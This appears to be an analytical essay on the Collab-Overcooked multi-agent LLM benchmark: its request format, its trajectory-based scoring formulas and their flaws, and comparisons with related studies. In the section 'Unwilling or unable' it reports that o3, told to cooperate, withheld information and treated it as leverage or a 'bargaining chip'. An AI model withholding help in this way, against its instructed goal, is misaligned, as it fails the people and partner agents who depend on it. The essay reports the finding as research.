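Suppose two cooks each hold a tray of slices and there is one oven, which takes three time steps per tray. If they arrive together, one of them has to wait. They are competing only for the oven, so a fixed rule about who goes first is enough, and they don't need to discuss it. A competition fails when neither agent gives way, or when both do. That rule wouldn't help in an exchange, where Bob is waiting for slices that don't exist until Alice cuts a pumpkin. An exchange fails when an agent doesn't notice what its partner lacks, or notices too late.

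Collab-Overcooked mainly tests exchange between the agents. Only Bob can reach the oven and the pot, and only Alice can reach the chopping board and the blender, so they never queue for the same utensil. At level 6 Bob has to fit four processing jobs into one oven and one pot, but that is a scheduling problem for a single agent. Unlike in Cramped Room, the agents also can't get in each other's way when they move.

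The agents could compete only for counter space. The kitchen description given to Bob lists three counters within reach. If each holds one object, as in the original game, Alice could fill all three with things Bob can't use yet and leave no room for the thing he needs. A pair that follows the reference trajectory for the pumpkin soup avoids this, since it never has more than two objects on the counters at once.

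A high score in this kitchen is therefore good evidence that two agents can supply each other, but not that they can share a stove. Testing whether they can share requires a different layout. *Beyond Task Success* adds layouts to the benchmark in which either agent can finish the dish alone, so both may head for the same station.

### Why there are only two agents

Sun and colleagues wanted a kitchen where collaboration is necessary, and two agents with separate stations are enough for that. Adding a third cook wouldn't change whether cooperation is required unless that cook also had a station the others couldn't reach. Having only two agents also makes it easy to trace each request to the one partner who could have answered it.

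The weakness of using only two agents is that it removes much of what makes teamwork difficult. Bob never has to work out whom to ask, because Alice is his only partner. Suppose a third agent, Carol, took over the chopping board. Bob would ask Carol for pumpkin slices, and Carol would have to realise that she needs to ask Alice for a pumpkin. If the slices didn't arrive, Bob wouldn't know which of them to ask about the delay. If Carol and Alice could both reach the board, each might leave the cutting to the other. Adding more ingredients to a two-agent task wouldn't create these problems.

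*CoLLAB* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein) lists the number of agents, along with the complexity of the decisions, among the ways a benchmark can be scaled up. Hyun, Waytowich and Chen (2025) argue in *CREW-Wildfire* that environments that are small, simple or fully visible to the agents are of limited use for assessing multi-agent systems. Collab-Overcooked is both small and fully visible. If a pair of models fails in it, adding more partners is unlikely to help, but a pair that succeeds may still struggle in a team of five, which has ten pairs to coordinate instead of one.

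## How one agent asks the other for an action

Bob has the recipe and Alice has the ingredients, so every game of Collab-Overcooked has to begin with a message from Bob. He writes it once in plain English, for Alice's model to read, and once as a request, which is a message in a fixed format that names the action the sender is asking its partner to perform. Software can count and check requests much more easily than ordinary sentences.

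### One request, step by step

Sun and colleagues show a game in which DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, plays both agents. The order is a baked bell pepper. Both agents' hands and all the utensils are empty.

A program first assembles a prompt of about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) for Bob's model. The rules of the game, the actions each agent can perform and the answer format are the same in every prompt. At each step, the program adds the recipe, the state of the kitchen, the conversation so far and a record of Bob's earlier actions. It also adds what both agents plan to do next, so Bob can see Alice's intentions without asking. Alice's prompt has the same structure but no recipe.

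Bob's model answers in three parts. The first is an analysis, in which it works out that the recipe starts with a bell pepper and that only Alice can reach the ingredient dispenser. The second is a plan:

```
request('pickup(bell_pepper, ingredient_dispenser)');
request('place_obj_on_counter()')
```

Each request can contain only one action, so Bob needs two requests. In the third part, the message, Bob asks Alice in English to pick up a bell pepper and place it on the counter.

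Once one agent sends a message, the two take turns to speak until one of them writes an end marker or they reach a limit on the number of rounds. Bob puts the end marker after his first message, so Alice never answers in words. The same thing happens in all four games that Sun and colleagues print. The agents could ask questions or make counter-proposals, but in these games each exchange is a single instruction.

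Alice's model then writes its own analysis and plan. The prompt defines a request as adding an action to the partner's list of planned actions, but Alice's model can still change what Bob asked for when it writes the new plan. In this game it copies his two actions exactly.

A rule-based validator checks the planned actions before the game carries them out. It rejects actions that are impossible in the current state, such as cooking in an empty pot, and actions with wrong parameters, such as a station that doesn't exist. After a rejection, the software adds an error message to the prompt and the model tries again, until its actions are valid or it runs out of attempts. Once the actions pass, the game carries them out and shows both agents the new state of the kitchen. ProAgent had a similar validator.

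### Memory and reflection

Two simple modules carry information from one step to the next. The memory module lists the actions the agent has completed. The reflection module stores the model's comments on its own invalid actions, and the prompt presents them as lessons from past failures.

Both modules are about the agent itself. Bob's memory doesn't record which of his requests Alice has carried out, so he has to infer this by comparing the conversation with the current state of the kitchen. If he has already put the pumpkin slices in the oven, he has to remember why they are no longer on the counter, or he may ask for them again.

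Reflection covers only mistakes that trigger an error message from the validator. If Bob tries to cook in an empty pot, the validator returns an error and he can reflect on it. If he asks for a carrot when the recipe needs a pumpkin, Alice can fetch it without breaking any rule, so there is no error message to learn from. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that both modules are basic and could be much improved. Their scores therefore measure the model together with this particular software, and a better record of past requests might raise them without any change to the model.

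### Good and bad requests, good and bad responses

A request can be good or bad, and so can the response to it, which makes four outcomes. Sun and colleagues print an example of each. (Their headings for the second and third are the wrong way round, but the descriptions underneath are right.)

| Dish | Actions Bob requests | Actions Alice plans | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baked bell pepper | pick up pepper, place on counter | the same | good | good |
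| Pumpkin and chickpea stew | cut | pick up pumpkin, put on board, cut | bad | good |
| Cauliflower and lentil patty | pick up cauliflower, put on board, cut, place on counter | the same, but with a wrong name for the dispenser | good | bad |
| Eggplant and chickpea stew | cut, place on counter | the same | bad | bad |

In the pumpkin game, Alice was planning to put a whole pumpkin on the counter, where Bob could not have cut it. He was right to step in, and he clearly asked her to pick up the pumpkin and then cut it on the chopping board. But his formal request included only the cutting, and the pumpkin had to be put on the board first. Alice noticed the missing step and added it. The request still counts as a failure, although a human assistant would probably not have noticed anything wrong with the instruction.

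Bob left out the same step in the eggplant game. Alice was already holding the eggplant, and he asked her to cut it and place the slices on the counter. This time she copied his two actions as they stood, and the plan failed because the board was empty. The difference between the two games lies in Alice, who checked the instruction against the state of the kitchen in one and not in the other. (Sun and colleagues say Bob also forgot to ask for the slices to go on the counter, but that request is there. What he forgot was asking Alice to pick them up from the board.)

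In the cauliflower game, Bob's request counts as good even though it also leaves out picking up the slices, so Alice would have reached the counter empty-handed. The request passes because it only has to advance the task, and its first three actions do. Alice's response fails because she wrote "dispenser" instead of "ingredient_dispenser", though her analysis shows that she had understood what Bob wanted. The validator is there to send such errors back for correction, and counting this one as a failure to respond confuses a naming error with a failure to collaborate.

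### Premature, repeated and irrelevant requests

To study bad requests more closely, Sun and colleagues took situations from earlier games, had models write the next request, and sorted the failures by hand. They distinguish three errors:

- A *premature* request asks for an action before its turn. Bob asks Alice to cut a pumpkin that isn't on the board yet.
- A *repeated* request asks for something that should already have happened. Alice has put the slices on the counter, and Bob asks her to pick up a pumpkin.
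- An *irrelevant* request asks for something that no step of the task needs, such as an egg for the pumpkin soup.

The errors may need different remedies. A model that makes premature or repeated requests may understand the recipe but have lost track of which step it is on, so a better record of progress should help. A better record would do little for a model that asks for an egg. Bob's request in the pumpkin game fits the definition of a premature request, but it could just as accurately be called incomplete.

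All three errors occur in requests that an agent makes, but an agent can also fail by not asking. Suppose Bob has the soup cooking, needs a dish, and waits for Alice to bring one without telling her. He has made none of the three errors, but the soup stays in the pot. This failure lowers the initiating score, because the score is a share of all the collaborations the recipe requires.

### What the fixed format makes easy and what it hides

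The format is useful mainly because it removes judgement from the counting. If Bob wrote only "we could use some pumpkin over here", someone would have to decide whether that was a request, which action he wanted, and whether Alice's next move answered it. When he writes `request('cut(chopping_board0)')` instead, a program can decide all of this, so two research teams will get the same count from the same game.

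The drawback is that the request spells out the partner's action, so Alice can often respond by copying Bob's list into her own plan. She did this in both the bell pepper and eggplant games, but one response succeeded and the other failed, so the difference came entirely from Bob. The roles also encourage Alice to follow Bob, because his prompt calls him the chef and tells him to direct his teammate, while Alice is the assistant. Sun and colleagues found that most models respond better than they initiate, and attributed this to how well models follow instructions. That seems right, but it also means that a high responding score is weak evidence of anything beyond following instructions.

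A request for a result would be a harder test. If Bob asked for "pumpkin slices on the counter", Alice would have to work out the five actions herself, check the state of the board and decide when to start. The current format leaves nearly all of that planning to Bob, which makes his job harder than it is for most people giving instructions in a kitchen and makes Alice's easier.

Help that nobody asked for is hard to credit. Alice might see the pot cooking, guess that Bob will soon need a dish, and leave one on the counter. A good assistant would do this in a real kitchen, but here there is no request to count, and therefore no response. A pair that always worked this way could serve every meal on time and still score poorly for collaboration. The same problem arises if Bob mentions the dish in his message but forgets to write the formal request. Yuan and colleagues later removed the request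 action, so that all help is unrequested.

Even correct requests can slow a pair down. *Beyond Task Success* reports that teams with high success rates still often had delayed or unfulfilled requests and needed corrections from the verifier. Some apparent differences between models may also come from the software around them. *The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents*, which also uses Collab-Overcooked, warns that the design of this software can significantly affect an agent's measured performance.

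### Agents trained with and without messages

Collab-Overcooked can't measure how much messages contribute, because both agents can always send them. An earlier paper, *Verco* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), compared agents that could send messages with agents that couldn't. Its agents make salads in a kitchen of seven by seven squares. Each sees only the five-by-five area around itself, so agents can use messages to tell their partner about things out of view. The agents share a room on one map, but on the other they have to pass ingredients across a table that separates them.

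Both agents run on LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, with one set of added weights for writing messages and another for choosing actions. To train the message weights, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 what both agents could see and had it write a message of up to ten words for each of them. LLaMA-7B then learned to produce similar messages from one agent's view alone. Li and colleagues then froze the message weights and trained the action weights by trial and error. A correct dish earned 1 point and chopping the right item earned 0.2, with small deductions for wrong deliveries, collisions and time.

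Li and colleagues mainly compare their agents with TWOSOME, a method that trains a language model to choose actions in much the same way but without sending messages. They report that their agents earned more points and finished sooner. They give learning curves over four training runs but no table of final scores, so it's hard to say how large the gain was.

The replays described in the paper give a better idea of what the messages did. In the shared room, two silent agents both went for the tomato, got in each other's way and lost time. With messages, Alice suggested that Bob take the tomato, Bob suggested that Alice fetch the bowl, and they split up. In the separate rooms, Alice reminded Bob to pass the tomato over the table for her to chop. Without the reminder, he might not have realised that she needed it. So messages helped the agents divide the work where cooperation was optional,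 and prompted a hand-off where the layout required it.

Some of the gain may be due to GPT-4. The agents with messages had learned from this stronger model, which was given both halves of the situation and could make sure its two suggestions fitted together. A fairer comparison would have also given the silent agents GPT-4's advice in another form, such as by training them on actions it had chosen.

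### Asking for information and volunteering it

Bob asks for actions, but a partner can also ask for knowledge or offer it. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested asking and offering separately in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*. Their task is a tabletop puzzle that divides the work much as Collab-Overcooked does. Two players sit on opposite sides of the table and must sort objects into four bins. Each can reach two of the bins and the middle of the table, and each has only some of the clues about where objects go. A clue might be that two objects belong in the same bin, or in bins on the same side. Unlike Alice and Bob, each player has knowledge the other lacks.

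Players make one move per turn, which can be placing an object or sending a message, so each message uses up a turn. Peng and colleagues trained small models for four versions of the game. In the first, players could share clues and ask for them. In the second, they could share but not ask. In the third, they could ask, but could share a clue only if the partner had asked about an object in it. In the fourth, they couldn't communicate. Each version had 300 test games with four to six objects, and a copy of the same model played the partner.

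The table gives the percentage of games won by Llama3.1-8B. "Reasoning" means the model wrote out its thoughts before each move. The verifier checks up to four candidate moves and picks the first one consistent with the rules, the conversation and everything that follows from the player's clues.

| Allowed messages | No reasoning | No reasoning, verifier | Reasoning | Reasoning, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
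| share and ask | 27 | 53 | 59 | 89 |
| share only | 26 | 40 | 37 | 65 |
| ask, share when asked | 34 | 52 | 57 | 83 |
| none | 85 | 94 | 38 | 54 |

Players that could ask for clues beat players that could only volunteer them in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the twelfth was almost a tie. The comparisons covered three small trained models, with and without reasoning and the verifier. Asking probably worked better because the partner learns from a question what is missing, while a volunteer has to guess. Without the verifier, 79% of the clues that share-only players offered were redundant, compared with under 1% when players could share only in reply to a question.

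Among players that could both share clues and ask for them, 13% of questions went unanswered, and 15% were about something the asker already knew, much like Bob's repeated requests. The published error rates imply that these players shared clues about ten times as often as they asked for them, so this version, which had the most wins of those with messages, relied mainly on sharing.

Players that couldn't communicate had the best result in the table. Without reasoning or a verifier, silent Llama3.1-8B won 85% of its games and the older Llama3-8B won 81%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to guessing, helped by patterns the models had memorised in training. A wrong placement used up a move but had little other effect, so a player could keep trying bins until one was right. The result varied by model, and silent Qwen2.5-7B won only 35%. When silent Llama3.1-8B wrote out its reasoning, its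 success rate fell from 85% to 38%.

Peng and colleagues then had 30 people play 12 games each with the verifier-assisted models. People won 92% of games with a partner that could share and ask, and 91% with a silent one, in about 19 moves either way. The silent partner made 3.6 rejected placements per game, compared with 1.9 for the partner that could share and ask, and people found its behaviour the most confusing. They still sent it about three messages per game, which it never answered.

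Pairs whose players had different abilities to communicate did worse than the best pair with matching abilities. With the verifier, two players that could both share and ask won 89% of games. When one could only share and the other could only ask and reply, they won 41%, because only the first player's clues were passed on. The first player never asked anything, so the second was never allowed to share. The divided kitchen also gives its players different abilities to communicate, but this does less harm there because Alice has no part of the recipe that Bob needs.

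How well agents do without communicating depends on how much a wrong guess sets them back. In the puzzle, it wastes one move. In Collab-Overcooked, if Alice wrongly guessed that the soup needed a carrot, she would use five actions to slice one and pass it over, and the time limit allows for few such mistakes. A wrong delivery removes the food from the game and often ends any chance of success. Silent agents should therefore find the divided kitchen much harder, at least while only one of them knows the recipe. But the puzzle shows that a pair can win most of its games without sharing the knowledge divided between them, so whether a task requires communication has to be tested with silent agents rather than inferred from the task's design.

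### Unwilling or unable

A partner that doesn't help may not have understood how to, or may have decided not to. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tried to distinguish the two by automating one side of the exchange. In their task, ten copies of a model work in an imaginary company for 20 rounds. One hundred pieces of information, such as sales figures, are spread among the agents, and each agent always has two reports to complete, which need four pieces each. A public directory shows who has what. Sending a piece carries no penalty, and the sender keeps a copy. The agents' instructions are to cooperate and to maximise the whole group's revenue.

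Yadav and colleagues express the models' results as a percentage of the 204 reports completed by a simple program that asks for everything it needs, sends everything others ask for and submits every finished report. They ran each of eight models from 2025 in three conditions. In the first, the agents did everything themselves. In the second, the software made all the requests, and the agents had to answer them. In the third, the software answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask and submit. A low score in the second condition suggests a failure to share, and a low score in the third suggests a failure to ask or to finish the work.

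The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers added three explicit rules to the instructions: request all the information you need, send what others request, and submit as soon as you can.

| Model | Agents do everything | Software asks | Software answers | Change in output with explicit rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | +83% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | +25% |
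| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | +99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | +78% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | +21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | +64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | +6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | +2% |

OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of unwillingness. It did nearly perfect work when the software answered on its behalf, so it knew how to ask and submit, but its output fell sharply when other agents depended on it to share. A search of the notes that agents wrote before acting also suggests unwillingness. In 39% of its notes, o3 wrote about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting its own reports first. In one, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", though agents had nothing to bargain for in the game. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of the value of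 a report, raised o3's output from 34 reports to 100.

The evidence is weaker for o3-mini, which Yadav and colleagues also class as uncooperative. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when the software took over the asking. If o3-mini had simply been unwilling to share, automating the requests shouldn't have made the group so much worse. It also submitted only 61% of the reports for which it had all the pieces, down from 95%, and submitting a report doesn't involve sharing. Only 0.1% of its notes mentioned withholding or leverage. The number of automatic requests may simply have overwhelmed it.

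Spelling out the procedure seems to help many models, whatever was wrong with them. Yadav and colleagues conclude instead that explicit rules roughly double the output of models limited by ability, while small payments help models limited by willingness. But the model whose output doubled was GPT-5-mini, which did excellent work when the software answered for it and shared badly, so by their own test its problem was willingness. Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4.1-mini, which were worst at asking and submitting, gained 21% and 64%. One of the three rules is to send what others request, so it isn't surprising that the rules also helped models that had been holding back.

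This affects how to read scores from Collab-Overcooked, because its prompts already instruct the chef to follow the recipe, ask the assistant for ingredients, work in parallel and deliver the food. A model might do worse if its only instruction were to cooperate. But Alice has little reason to hold anything back in this kitchen. She has no order of her own to finish and no earnings to compare with Bob's, so the bargaining that ruined o3's results would have no basis here. When she fails to respond, inability is the more likely explanation.

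Automating one side would also work in the cooking task. A scripted Bob could request the next correct action in the reference trajectory, so that his mistakes would not affect the measurement of Alice's responses. A scripted Alice could carry out every request that is possible and do nothing else, so that any failed dish would be Bob's fault. The scripted Bob should ask for only a few actions at a time, to avoid the problem that may have affected o3-mini. Having him occasionally leave out a step, as the unscripted Bob did with the pumpkin and the eggplant, would also show how often Alice notices.

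## Scoring actions and requests against a reference trajectory

Sun and colleagues compare each agent's actions with the dish's reference trajectory using a formula they call the Trajectory Efficiency Score, or TES:

TES = (1 + b²)D / (m + b²n)

Here *m* is the number of actions in the reference, *n* is the number the agent has taken, and *D* is the number that match. The constant *b*, set to 0.95, determines how much wasted actions lower the score. If a dish has several references, the program works out the score for each and keeps the highest.

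The formula is a weighted harmonic mean of D/m, the share of the job the agent has done, and D/n, the share of its actions that were useful. When *b* is 0.95, D/m has 53% of the weight and D/n has 47%. An agent that performs every reference action and nothing else scores 1, and one that matches none scores 0.

### What counts as a match

The formula is adapted from ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely one text reproduces another. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed (1cademy, *ROUGE-L Metric*). In the cooking task, each action takes the place of a word.

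Sun and colleagues write that TES differs from ROUGE-L because it takes account of both order and redundancy. But ROUGE-L does that too, since the matching words must be in order and extra words lower the score. The real difference is in *D*. Their prose describes it as the length of the longest matching subsequence, which sounds just like ROUGE-L, but their formula is stricter:

D = the largest *d* for which the agent performed g₁, g₂, …, g_d in that order

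The *g*s are the reference actions, numbered from the start. Other actions may come in between, but the match has to begin with the first reference action and can't skip any. (The printed formula has "for all" where it needs "there exist", but the intention is clear.)

They illustrate the difference with an agent that should chop some tofu and put it on the counter. After chopping the tofu, the agent picks up an egg instead.

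| | Reference | Agent | Match under ROUGE-L | Match under TES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pick up tofu | pick up tofu | yes | yes |
| 2 | put it on the board | put it on the board | yes | yes |
| 3 | cut | cut | yes | yes |
| 4 | pick up chopped tofu | pick up egg | no | no |
| 5 | place object on counter | place object on counter | yes | no |
| Score | | | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Both lists have five actions, so *b* cancels out and each score is the number of matches divided by five. ROUGE-L counts the last action as a match because the command for putting something on the counter doesn't name the object. Under the stricter rule, the fifth action doesn't count because the fourth was missed. If *D* were an ordinary longest common subsequence, TES would also be 0.8, so the published result of 0.6 confirms that the formula is right and the written description is imprecise.

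The block ends when the agent does the missing step. If it goes back for the chopped tofu and puts that on the counter, all five reference actions match. It has then taken seven actions, and its score is 0.841.

This rule prevents an egg from being counted as tofu, but it checks only the actions, not the state of the kitchen. If Alice puts the pumpkin slices on the counter and then picks them up again, she keeps all five matches and loses only the penalty for one wasted action, although Bob has nothing to cook. *Action Sequencing*, part of the documentation for a benchmark of agents that act in simulated surroundings, describes a test that also looks for a matching subsequence of actions but then checks whether the required facts are true at the end. A similar check in the kitchen would detect that the counter was empty.

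### Alice's seven actions

For the pumpkin soup, Alice's reference has seven actions: five to slice a pumpkin and pass it over, and two to pass a dish. If she makes no mistakes, her score rises like this:

| Correct actions so far | TES | Gain from the latest action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.191 |
| 3 | 0.588 | 0.156 |
| 4 | 0.717 | 0.129 |
| 5 | 0.826 | 0.109 |
| 6 | 0.919 | 0.093 |
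| 7 | 1.000 | 0.081 |

The third row, for example, comes from (1.9025 × 3) / (7 + 0.9025 × 3) = 0.588.

The first action adds about three times as much to the score as the last, even though the soup needs all seven. This is because each new action also raises *n*, so the same increase in *D* is divided by a larger number. An agent that has wasted no actions therefore scores 0.5 when it has done only about a third of its work.

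To judge a single step, Sun and colleagues subtract the score before it from the score after it. They call the result the Incremental Trajectory Efficiency Score, or ITES:

ITES = TES(earlier actions + new actions) − TES(earlier actions)

Suppose Alice has picked up the pumpkin, put it on the board and cut it, so her score is 0.588. If she now picks up the slices, the score rises to 0.717, an increment of +0.129. If she fetches an egg instead, it falls to 0.538, an increment of −0.050. At this point, a correct action raises the score by more than twice as much as a wasted one lowers it.

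### Progress completeness

Progress completeness is the average of the two agents' TES at the end of a run:

progress completeness = (TES for Alice + TES for Bob) / 2

It distinguishes between failures that a success rate treats alike. A pair that never starts the soup gets 0, while a pair that leaves the finished soup in the pot gets most of the credit. But it can also rank runs in an odd order. These four runs are invented, with scores calculated from the published reference for the pumpkin soup:

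| Run | Alice: matched / taken | Bob: matched / taken | Alice's TES | Bob's TES | Progress completeness | Soup served? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow the reference | 7 / 7 | 9 / 9 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | yes |
| Alice brings the dish first | 5 / 7 | 9 / 9 | 0.714 | 1.000 | 0.857 | yes |
| Alice never brings the dish | 5 / 5 | 6 / 6 | 0.826 | 0.792 | 0.809 | no |
| Alice wastes seven actions, Bob four | 7 / 14 | 9 / 13 | 0.678 | 0.826 | 0.752 | yes |

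The pair that never serves the soup scores higher than the wasteful pair that does. Some of the waste may be harmless. Alice can finish all her work by the time Bob puts the slices in the oven, so if she then fetches a few unnecessary ingredients, she lowers the score without delaying the soup. It is reasonable to penalise this in a measure of efficiency, but because a failed pair can outscore a successful one, researchers should report progress completeness together with the success rate, as Sun and colleagues do.

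The dish-first run has a different problem. Alice performs the same seven actions as in the reference, but in another order. When she brings the dish, the next action the program has to match is "pick up a pumpkin", so her two dish actions don't match. When the program reaches the dish actions in the reference, she has already done them, so those go unmatched too. Her order is only slightly slower, but it is scored as if she had skipped two actions and done two useless ones.

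Progress completeness doesn't measure time. The references contain no waiting, and it is unclear from the formulas whether an agent's waiting counts towards *n*. The human results suggest that it doesn't. Pairs of people averaged 99.4% on level 3 dishes when they had 20 seconds for each step, which would have been impossible if even one wait by each player had counted. The same reasoning suggests that Bob's requests don't count as his actions. Two agents can therefore stand still for several steps without lowering their score, as long as they finish within the time limit.

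### Two agents, two different plans

Each reference is a joint plan made up of a list for Alice and a matching list for Bob. But the program chooses the best reference for each agent separately, so it may compare Alice with one plan and Bob with another.

Suppose the references for a pumpkin and chickpea stew include one plan that starts with the pumpkin and one that starts with the chickpea. Alice follows the pumpkin plan and puts the slices on the counter. Bob follows the chickpea plan, so he leaves the slices and waits. When Alice brings the chickpea, he puts it in the pot and goes back for the slices. Each agent has followed its part of one plan perfectly, so both score 1, and so does the pair. But together they haven't followed either plan, and the stew starts cooking about two actions late.

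Choosing one reference for the pair would fix this. The program would average the two agents' scores within each joint plan, then take the highest average. In this example, Alice or Bob would lose some credit under either plan, so the pair would score lower for following different plans.

The kitchen limits how far the two can diverge, because Bob can't pick up an object that Alice hasn't supplied. The problem is therefore mostly order and delay. It should matter most for dishes with several ingredients, which can be made in more than one sensible order.

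### The initiating and responding scores

The initiating score is the share of required collaborations for which an agent made a request that advanced the task. The responding score is the share for which the partner's response did so. Sun and colleagues define "advanced the task" as an increment above zero:

initiating score = (number of requests with an increment above 0) / N

responding score = (number of responses with an increment above 0) / N

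*N* is the number of collaborations the task requires. To score a request from Bob, the program adds the requested actions to Alice's history as if she had carried them out, and checks whether her TES rises. To score Alice's response, it does the same with the actions she chose.

For example, in the eggplant stew task, Bob asks Alice to cut an eggplant and place it on the counter, but the eggplant isn't on the board yet. Her reference for this kind of stew has nine actions. If she has only picked up the eggplant, her TES is 0.192. Neither requested action can match until the eggplant is on the board, so adding them lowers the score to 0.163. The increment is −0.030, and the request fails. Alice copies the two actions into her plan, so her response has the same increment and also fails.

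Scoring by an ordinary longest subsequence, which allows skipped steps, would have reversed both results. The reference contains picking up, cutting and placing in that order, so the score would have risen to 0.488. The rule against skipping steps therefore makes the program reject instructions that Alice couldn't carry out.

Premature, repeated and irrelevant requests all have increments of zero or less, so the initiating score can't distinguish them. Sun and colleagues therefore had to sort the failed requests by hand.

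### How little a request needs to achieve

An increment only has to be above zero, which is an easy requirement to meet. For example, after Alice has taken her three correct actions, Bob could meet it by asking for the correct fourth action along with some useless ones, such as fetching an egg and putting it down.

| Requested actions | TES afterwards | Increment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 useful | 0.717 | +0.129 | success |
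| 1 useful, 1 wasted | 0.661 | +0.073 | success |
| 1 useful, 2 wasted | 0.613 | +0.025 | success |
| 1 useful, 3 wasted | 0.571 | −0.017 | failure |

The first three requests each count as one success, although two of them would have Alice do something pointless. The increments reflect this difference, but the initiating score uses only their sign.

The general rule follows from the formula. Suppose a request contains *r* actions, of which *u* match the next steps of the reference. As long as the same reference remains the best match, the increment is above zero when

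u / r > b² / (1 + b²) × TES

where TES is the score before the request. With *b* at 0.95, the useful share has to be more than 0.474 times the current score. TES can't be higher than 1, so a request always succeeds if at least half of its actions are useful.

At the start of a game the score is 0, and a request passes if it contains at least one useful action, no matter how many useless ones it also contains. Bob's incomplete request for the cauliflower patty has three useful actions out of four, so it passes easily.

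The threshold for crediting a request also depends on how wasteful the partner has been. If Alice has made three correct moves and seven useless ones, her TES is 0.356. Bob could then ask for one useful action and four useless ones and still get credit, but the same request would fail if Alice had been efficient. Requests become easier to pass as Alice's history gets worse, which is the opposite of what one would want from a measure of Bob's skill.

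A larger *b* would make the test stricter. If *b* were 2, the request with one useful and one wasted action would lower Alice's TES from 0.789 to 0.741 and fail. Reporting the average increment alongside the share of successes would also help, because a pair whose requests are half useless would have a lower average than one whose requests are all useful.

### A response can only be as good as its request, unless Alice improves it

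The responding score compares Alice's actions with the reference, which she has never seen, rather than with what Bob asked her to do. If Bob asks for an egg for the pumpkin soup, her response fails if she brings one and succeeds if she ignores him and puts pumpkin slices on the counter. A partner without the recipe usually can't know that the egg is wrong, so the score can count Bob's mistake against Alice.

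When Alice copies a request exactly, the program adds the same actions to the same history to score both Bob's request and her response, so their increments must be equal. If Alice always copied requests, every bad request would therefore lead to a bad response. Sun and colleagues found that failed responses often followed failed requests, and they concluded that making requests was the main bottleneck. Some of this correlation comes from the formulas and would appear with any obedient partner, though their conclusion may well be right.

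The same fact complicates their explanation for why most models respond better than they initiate. They credit the models' skill at following instructions, but copying the formal requests would only make the two scores equal. To score higher than Bob, Alice has to improve on his request. She may be following his English message, which is sometimes more complete, or filling in a missing step, as she did with the pumpkin. The gap between the scores is therefore more interesting than either score alone, because it includes the cases where Alice repaired a bad request.

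Even so, the gap doesn't show how often she did that. Suppose a set of tasks requires ten collaborations, and Bob makes six good requests and four bad ones. One Alice carries out all six good requests and repairs one bad one. Another carries out only four good requests but repairs three bad ones. Both have a responding score of 0.7, although the first is more reliable at carrying out good requests and the second shows more judgement about bad ones.

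| | Good responses to 6 good requests | Good responses to 4 bad requests | Responding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable Alice | 6 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Independent Alice | 4 | 3 | 0.7 |

Splitting the responses by the quality of the request would separate the two. Sun and colleagues do this for four models when analyzing failures on level 3 dishes, but their main responding scores combine all responses, regardless of request quality.

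Naming errors also lower the responding score, as in the cauliflower game. *Action Sequencing* has separate error rates for output the program can't read and for actions involving nonexistent objects. A similar breakdown would keep such errors out of a score for collaboration.

### Requests beyond the required number

Both formulas divide by the number of collaborations a task requires, but Bob can make more requests than that. For example, if a soup requires seven collaborations, Bob might make ten requests, with one good request for each collaboration and three more for a pumpkin that is already on the board. Sun and colleagues don't explain how they treat the extra three, even though the choice affects the score.

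| Treatment of extra requests | Initiating score |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 7 / 7 = 1.00 |
| Divide by all requests made | 7 / 10 = 0.70 |
| Score only the first seven, three of which are bad | 4 / 7 = 0.57 |

Without a penalty for extra requests, a model could raise its score by requesting everything repeatedly until each request happened to be right. But if every extra request is penalized, a model that corrects an error may score no better than one that leaves it uncorrected. A reasonable compromise would be to report both the share of required collaborations for which Bob eventually made a good request and the share of all his requests that were good.

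It is also unclear whether the score counts requests or single actions. In the printed games, Sun and colleagues judge everything Bob asks for at one moment as a single request, even if it contains four actions. In their analysis of failures, they test each collaborative action separately. If *N* is seven because the soup has seven collaborative actions, and Bob covers them all in two well-written requests, he would score 2/7 by whole requests but 7/7 by single actions. Researchers who want to reproduce or extend the scores should follow the released evaluation code on both points and state the rule along with the results.

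Neither score measures how long Alice takes to respond or whether Bob had to ask twice. *Beyond Task Success* adds such checks to the same benchmark by searching each run's records for redundant work, slow responses and unhelpful messages.

### Whether the list of right answers is complete

All of these scores assume that the references include every good way to make the dish. Sun and colleagues consider this realistic for tasks as narrow as theirs, whose references they call "exhaustively definable and conveniently traversed", meaning that someone can list them all and a program can search them. Doing this is practical for 30 dishes and two agents.

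The defence works better for the fastest plans than for all valid ones. For the pumpkin soup, Alice can do the same seven actions in at least four orders. She can bring the dish before she touches the pumpkin, after putting it on the board, after cutting it, or after passing the slices over. All four orders produce a finished soup, but only the last is in the reference. Each of the others has a TES of 0.714.

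The missing orders also affect the initiating score. If Bob starts by asking for the dish, none of the actions he requests match the beginning of the reference, so his request fails, and Alice's response fails for the same reason. Once the dish is on the counter, Bob has no reason to ask for it again, and neither agent can earn the missing credit without unnecessary work.

Bob's score should not be lower just because he chose a slower order of steps. The increment is supposed to measure whether a request advances the task, and bringing a dish does advance it. A fairer program would accept every valid order and measure speed separately, for example by comparing the finishing time with the best possible time.

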